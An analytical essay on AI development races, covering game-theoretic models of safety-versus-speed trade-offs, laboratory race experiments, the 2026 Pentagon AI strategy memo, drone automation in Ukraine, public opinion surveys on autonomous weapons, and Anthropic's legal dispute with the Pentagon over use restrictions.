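A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and that team's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

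Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without letting the other team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, which gives it a payoff of almost s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until the laggard is indifferent between the two:

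s − lead = s × (1 − e), so s = lead ÷ e

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with safety fixed at 1 whenever the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, but it has no reason to, because letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

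Both teams are worse off as a result. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 and the laggard 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if the leader could win with complete safety. But an agreement to be completely safe would not survive without enforcement, because the laggard could break it, win with a safety level just below 0.8, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader takes the risk because of what the laggard would otherwise do.

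One remedy is for the leader to reward the laggard for not racing. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement, because each has something to lose if it ends.

### Why more information can raise the risk

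One might expect that teams would race less recklessly if they knew more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
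| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, so it has less reason to make one. A team that learns it is weak knows it must take risks to have a chance of winning. When both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to give up most of its precautions. Whether revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private depends on the case, as the two rows show.

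Adding teams can also raise the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams but 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think that, in most cases, it is better for teams to merge than for new ones to form. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of what people can. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. With enough companies, they race even though each expects that building AGI would leave it worse off.

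### What later models change

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × d)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 55% if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20.

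When m is small, cutting corners gains a state little, so states stay careful. Public information is then safer than private information, because states that are far apart learn that they are, and compete less. Public information is more dangerous only when small leads are decisive and enmity is high. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity, so the Armstrong result is the extreme case of a wider model.

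Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the researchers' model but doesn't test it, because they chose it to illustrate their argument.

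Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster by making states more willing to deploy a weapon. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and two rivals both judge it too dangerous to use. If research reduces the chance to 20% and one of them then deploys the weapon, the risk rises from zero to 20%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this risk compensation. Once the weapon is safe enough that states would use it anyway, further research reduces the risk. States that are more hostile to each other reach that point sooner.

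In the Armstrong model, the risk is highest when two teams are level. Stafford and colleagues find that a bitter rival can be more dangerous when it is behind, but close enough to win by cutting corners on safety, than when it has caught up. In their model, a rival that is hopelessly behind gives up.

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that each choose when to stop developing a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances.

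If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, since even a monopolist accepts some risk for profit, so only the progress beyond that point results from rivalry. But if each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, stopping alone is unattractive, and both may continue until a disaster occurs. Faster monitoring mostly helps, though it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. For drones, this suggests that an agreement about factories would be easier to keep than one about software, because factories are easier to monitor.

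Rivalry can also delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar products that may be unsafe. Each can release its product now or spend another period testing it. An early release wins a larger share of the market but shows the other firm whether such products are safe. If the head start is valuable and the products are probably safe, both firms may release too early. If the danger is greater and testing is unreliable, each may prefer to wait for the other to release first, and a product can arrive later than would be best for the two firms together. If the danger is greater still, neither releases, with or without competition. Choi and colleagues say their model also applies to driverless cars.

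These models show what rivals would do if they calculated correctly and had the payoffs the modeller chose. They can't show how large the payoffs are in a real race, or whether people behave this way.

### Races in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI development race online for money. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. In each round, two players, each representing a company, chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, whatever the rival chose. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, a player earned 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe.

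The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they were tied. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

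The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

The rules may explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even in the 90% group, and can expect about 99 points there and about 103 in the 60% group. Choosing Unsafe once was therefore almost equally tempting in both groups.

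The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the fullest analyses, players who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not originally planned to test this, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance in the type of analysis they had registered. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

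The experiment had no participants who played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. It does suggest that one side's unsafe choice can encourage the other side to make one too, which is how a race to the bottom would develop.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They first checked whether the models understood it and found that a model could recite the rules and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence of what companies would do.

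Tabletop exercises let people playing governments and companies negotiate, bluff and form alliances, which can reveal moves that a modeller overlooked. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used this method in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025). But the players risk nothing real, and the organisers' scenario influences what they do, so the exercises can't measure how often actual rivals would deploy sooner than they think safe.

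### What changes when the AI controls a machine

Building hardware takes longer than copying software. Stafford and colleagues note that someone who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs materials and a factory, whereas someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself. If manufacturing determines how soon a developer can deploy, skipping a month of software tests saves little time, so the developer has less reason to skip them. In the Armstrong model, this smaller gain from skipping tests corresponds to a wider range of capability. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public information, doubling the range from 0–2 to 0–4 reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

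Slow production can also make holding back more dangerous. A country that waits to see whether its rival builds drones may not be able to build its own in time, so it loses the margin of safety that Jervis thought made cooperation easier. It could build the drones without the software that lets them choose targets, but its rival could not be sure the software was missing.

The models also differ in what happens after a failure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. But when a company's robot injures someone, its competitor may gain customers. Suppose the laggard in the earlier example would get 0.5 by waiting, whether the leader's product works or fails. It will then overtake only if its own product would have a better than even chance of working. The leader can therefore raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.7 without being overtaken, which reduces the chance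 of failure from 60% to 30%.

Customers can punish carelessness only if they find out about it. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, adds a chance that unsafe developers are found out and nobody uses their products, which leaves the market to careful teams. With the round payoffs of the laboratory game, and leaving aside the final prize, a team does better by being careful once that chance exceeds about 58% if its rival is careful, or about 32% if its rival is careless. The second threshold is lower because a careful team gets the whole market if its careless rival is found out.

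The pressure to be careful is likely to be weaker for AI weapons than for driverless taxis, unless commanders fear for their own troops or governments hold them to account. Taxi crashes on public streets are hard to hide, and passengers can choose another taxi. Armies, by contrast, can keep their accident records secret, and the civilians endangered by a faulty drone are not its customers. Even a drone that often hits the wrong target may help an army win if it hits enough of the right ones.

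## Are armed forces automating weapons because their rivals are?

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. In a memorandum, he told his commanders to expect a long race in military AI, in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend, so he was asking commanders to deploy some systems before anyone could be sure how they would behave.

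### What the memo orders

Hegseth started seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the armed forces. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

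The Pentagon's AI office reports every month how fast each project deploys and updates its systems. It also measures how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission results. Hegseth ordered no similar measure of errors or accidents. Suppose one team takes three months to field a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in ten flights, while another takes six months and cuts the rate to once in a hundred. The faster team gets the better score for speed. Its mission score may fall if the errors waste attacks, but perhaps not if they harm only bystanders.

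A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him telling an audience at SpaceX, "we are blowing up these barriers". The Pentagon's rule that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons comes from a department directive, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive it. The memo also demands contracts that permit "any lawful use" of AI, a condition that Anthropic later disputed.

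### Which premises Hegseth argues for

Hegseth assumes that rivals will automate their weapons whatever the United States does. He names no rival state, describes no rival programme, and does not consider whether the American push might speed up other countries' efforts.

He comes closest to arguing for the disadvantage premise. He expects AI to redefine military affairs within ten years, and he wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release because older ones quickly fall behind. This is a reason to think AI will matter in war, but it doesn't show that the side with the newest model wins, particularly if that model is also the least tested.

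He leaves out the premise that there is no alternative. He doesn't consider an agreement with a rival, and he doesn't compare new AI weapons with defences against a rival's.

The sentence about imperfect alignment states the balance-of-risk premise, but Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk. He also applies the same balance to very different systems, though speed might be worth the risk in office work and not in battle. One of the seven projects gives AI models to the department's three million staff, for whom a mistake will often mean a bad draft, while a mistake in Agent Network could mean a strike on the wrong building.

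Hegseth points to America's AI companies as proof that small competing teams with clear measures of success make fast progress. He may be right about how to move quickly, but this argument doesn't address whether to do so.

Hegseth's claim that America already leads its adversaries weakens the case for taking risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a longer lead leaves more room for caution. Hegseth could reply that a lead in software soon disappears, and that many of the barriers he wants to remove, such as slow data sharing, do little for safety. Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies testing weapons less.

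### American drones before and after the memo

The American drive for cheap drones began before the memo, and officials openly named China as the rival. The Biden administration announced Replicator in 2023, aiming to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. When the programme's future came into doubt, Robertson (2025) wrote in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that the military's ability to compete with China was at stake.

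Hegseth began his own drive for small drones in July 2025. His Drone Dominance programme chooses suppliers through contests called Gauntlets. After the second contest, in September 2026, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Air Force was meanwhile looking for swarms of AI-controlled drones to guard its bases (Peck, 2026, *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the forces' drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*).

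More drones do not necessarily mean more autonomy, since a pilot could fly each of the 60,000. Software that the Pentagon announced in November lets one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed machines, but the operator might still approve every target. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the announcement in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026). Announcements like this one give Russian planners a reason to expect more American automation, whatever the software can do. A test by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came closer to an autonomous weapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, four ground robots detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

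### What Chinese and Russian leaders say

Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government predicted "intelligent" warfare, admitted that its forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries. Chinese officials worried about American technology, and American officials were soon citing the size of China's forces to justify drones.

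Scharre (2021) recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that some Chinese scholars foresee a battlefield "singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. American writers call a similar scenario "hyperwar".

Governments in a security dilemma would make such statements, but so would governments that wanted the weapons for their own reasons and used a rival as an excuse. Weapons programmes are better evidence, though governments at peace rarely reveal how autonomous their weapons are. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones through Beijing. The parade showed that China was building such machines, but foreign observers could not tell how autonomous they were and might well assume the worst.

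### How jamming led to automation in Ukraine

Russian drones are easier to study because Ukrainians recover them from the battlefield. The war is also the clearest case of two armies responding to each other's technology.

A small attack drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. Both armies jam these signals. The link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the jammers that protect its target.

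Engineers found two ways around radio jamming. The simpler was to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Russia used such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine copied them. The cable can't be jammed, so the pilot keeps control until impact, but it adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. The other was onboard guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot has marked a target.

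Few drones had onboard guidance when it began to spread. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. These would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred of the about 4.5 million small drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, although Ukrainian firms make similar modules.

Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets by itself. The description comes from Russia's enemy, but it is consistent with CSIS's judgement that Russia has probably fielded such a system.

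These events do not show that either army automated its drones because the other had. Ukraine also jams drones, so Russia would have wanted one that could fly without a link even if Ukraine had never built one. Captured drones helped each side copy the other faster, but copying an enemy's solution to a shared problem is different from building a weapon for fear that only the enemy will have it. Ukraine adopted the fibre-optic cable because it worked, and would have adopted it just as readily if the idea had come from an ally.

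One side's AI creates a need for the other's most directly in defence. A defender cannot jam a drone that no longer depends on a link to its operator, so it has to shoot the drone down or block it with a net. If many drones arrive together, human gunners may be too slow, so the defender has a reason to automate its fire. Armies already automate fire against rockets and missiles. Scharre considers such automation necessary for the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles, but warns against extending it to wider areas of war.

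How much control people keep depends on the kind of drone:

| Drone | Who chooses the target | Can a person stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic | The pilot | Yes, until impact, if the cable holds |
| Onboard guidance for the last stretch | The pilot | Not once the link is lost |
| V2U, as Ukraine describes it | Software | Not without a working link |

With onboard guidance, the pilot might see a civilian car pull up beside the target and be unable to call off the attack. Jamming also creates pressure to let the drone choose its target. If a drone loses its link before anyone has found a target, it must search alone or fail. Controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable avoids both problems at short range, which weakens the claim that armed forces have no alternative to automation. Cable helps much less with drones that fly far behind the front.

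The war in Ukraine influences armies that are not fighting in it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI and are likely to accelerate competition between great powers. They base this on past cases and other research, and don't measure the size of the effect. New types of military organisation have spread in a similar way. Ukraine created a separate drone branch in 2024, Russia followed in 2025, and the United States announced its new command in 2026. Learning from a successful example explains why Russia followed an enemy and why the United States followed a country it had armed.

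### Low costs and eager suppliers

Drones would probably have spread even without rivalry between states. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by drug cartels in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartels have rivals too, but cheap drones were available to them whether or not America and China were competing.

Companies have their own reasons to encourage automation. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts of up to $200 million to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Experts interviewed for *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) said the Drone Dominance contests also reflect a wider effort to cultivate defence startups. A startup that depends on such contests gains if officials believe they are in a race, so its warnings about a rival are poor evidence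 of what the rival is doing. This doesn't prove that companies caused the purchases, since the Pentagon designed the contests.

The mix of motives differs between countries. In Ukraine, battlefield need explains most of the automation, and rivalry in AI adds urgency. The United States is not fighting on a front line where radio signals are jammed, so competition with China probably explains more of its buying. Even without that competition, the success of cheap drones in Ukraine would have been a strong reason to buy some.

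### Is there an AI arms race?

Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race" in his memo. Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, denied in 2021 that there was one. He used Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more comparable states increase military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 25%.

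By that standard, American spending on military AI was tiny. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that its largest benefits to a country may come from civilian uses.

Spending has risen since. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category that includes whole machines and so isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure. This was only about 1.4% of a total request of some $960 billion. The total had grown by roughly 5% a year since 2020, before adjusting for inflation, which is not abnormal by Wallace's standard. In January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase that would easily pass the threshold. But Wallace's definition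 requires abnormal growth on both sides, and China announced a 7.2% increase in its military budget for 2025, the same as in the two previous years.

Scharre's conclusion therefore holds by his own test, but spending is a poor measure of competition in AI. If an army adds autonomy to its existing drones through a software update, its budget hardly changes. Two armies could each hand more decisions to software because the other was doing so, while their spending grew at a normal rate.

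Scharre calls this danger a security dilemma. He quotes Robert Work, who as American deputy defence secretary in 2016 asked how the country should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this contest in speed to the evolution of predators and prey, in which both may get faster without either gaining an advantage. Financial markets have a similar problem, because programs that trade within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but two armies at war have no regulator to stop them.

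Scharre also fears that belief in a race will lead armies to cut testing short. Armies already tolerate many accidents, which accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. His most detailed example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19. Yet the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, which suggests that an army can create unsafe schedule pressure by itself.

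Scharre advised governments to invest in testing and to avoid claiming that there is an AI arms race, because the claim might encourage others to take shortcuts. Hegseth says there is such a race and lists testing among the blockers. This makes shortcuts more likely, but it doesn't prove that American weapons have become less reliable. Hegseth also wants continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from troops within days, which can reveal common faults quickly. Rare faults take much longer to rule out. To be 95% sure that a fault occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 flights, a team needs about 3,000 flights without seeing it. A team that has to report its speed every month has little reason to wait for that many flights.

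### Does news of a rival's weapons change public opinion?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a rival in a survey by telling some people about the rival's weapons, telling others nothing about them, and comparing the answers. They can't do this with the war in Ukraine, which nobody can rerun without Russian AI. However, these surveys measure the opinions of citizens rather than the motives of governments.

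The political scientist Michael Horowitz published early experiments on public support for autonomous weapons in the journal *Research & Politics* in 2016. When given no context, 48% of his American respondents opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, for example to protect American troops. It also rose when people heard that other countries were developing them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of a lecture he gave, published in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the public.

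Charli Carpenter criticised Horowitz's method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Her 2013 survey had found that a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. She objected that Horowitz gave people reasons to favour the weapons but none to fear them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was testing how much opposition would weaken when people heard arguments that politicians might really use. That is a good defence for a study of rivalry, because officials do tell voters that a rival is arming. But Carpenter's criticism still matters, because voters who also heard about malfunctions might change their minds again.

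*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override opposition to the weapons. The result for allies suggests that fear is only part of the explanation, because an ally's weapons are not normally a threat. People may also take another country's programme as a sign that the weapons are useful or acceptable. News of competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people who want their country to match a rival may still want both sides to accept limits.

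*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons rose from 39% to 53% when Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations developed the weapons first. Opposition fell from 48% to 32%. Axios adds that strong support rose from 12% to 25%. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. The scenario was hypothetical and the poll was not a randomised experiment, so some people may have changed their answers simply because the second question invited them to.

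The questions were about developing weapons, which many people distinguish from using them. A poll for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that only 21% of Americans wanted their country to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons (ITIF, 2026). Another 49% wanted it to research but not deploy them.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about rivals, because the experiment did not vary whether the enemy also had such weapons. People may care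 about falling behind even if they don't care much who the target is.

Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did affect opinion, and in similar ways in all four countries. In an earlier experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a United Nations-backed operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion moved quickly in its favour when its risk of misidentifying a target was even slightly lower. Telling people that commanders would take responsibility for civilian deaths had no clear effect. For these participants, the balance-of-risk premise depended on error rates, which Hegseth's measures do not include.

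The widest survey suggests that distrust of rivals plays only a small part in public opinion on military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) questioned 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

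The researchers then estimated how support for all six uses together varied with people's other views:

| One point more on a scale of | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Approval of military force | +0.17 |
| Belief that AI is risky | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.10 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 (no clear effect) |
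| Trust in major powers | −0.02 |

Moral opposition did reduce support for the fully autonomous system when the researchers examined it separately. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people with less trust in Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI, but even the difference between complete trust and complete distrust corresponded to only about 0.3 points of support. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including the United States and Taiwan.

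People who saw AI as risky were more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country must not leave a dangerous technology to others, which is the reasoning behind a security dilemma. But they note that these people may simply regard AI as important. A survey that questions people once can't distinguish between the two explanations or show that any of these views causes support.

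Opinion data also cannot show why governments automate weapons. Officials choose weapons based on secret intelligence, budgets and military advice, and few voters know the details. Hegseth signed his memo after Gallup had found more opposition than support for autonomous weapons, so he evidently did not need public approval. Officials can also raise support by announcing that a rival is ahead, then cite that support as a reason to build. Surveys can, however, show which policies voters would tolerate. The 2025 experiment suggests that American leaders could admit that rivals are building autonomous weapons without reducing public support for international limits.

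## What happens when a company refuses to supply the military?

If the no-difference version is right, then when one company refuses to supply the military, another will supply the same thing just as soon and with just as much harm. Real refusals can test this, because outsiders can often see who replaced the company, how quickly and on what terms. The best documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Two courts examined it, and a competitor published part of its own contract.

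### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on another military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two exclusions. Hegseth's January memorandum then extended the demand to every AI contract the department signs.

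Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

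Hegseth had told his commanders that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Anthropic, which had trained and tested the model, disagreed in one case. It thought that if the model chose whom to kill, the risk of error outweighed the risk of moving too slowly.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The Pentagon's worry about this was reasonable, since no commander would want to depend on such a call in battle. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. According to Lin's order,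 it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was in service.

### A replacement within hours

On 23 February xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to provide its model Grok for classified work on the terms that Anthropic was resisting. The next day Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. This was a version of the argument that a company's refusal makes no difference because another company will supply the military instead.

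At the same meeting, however, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The second threat also conflicts with the remark about other vendors, since a government has little reason to compel one company to sell what several others offer.

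Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon "just hours after", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

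The negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon would have had little reason to keep bargaining if it had thought the other models were as good.

### What the two courts decided

Hegseth acted under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets a defence secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system through its products. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines that risk more broadly. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in Washington.

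On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The same two restrictions had been in force while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work. The government's written case was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

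On 25 September, the appeal judges in Washington voted two to one to take the opposite view of the second designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the motive is irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement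 of restrictions".

Both rulings stand for now, because the majority accepted that Lin could be right about the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

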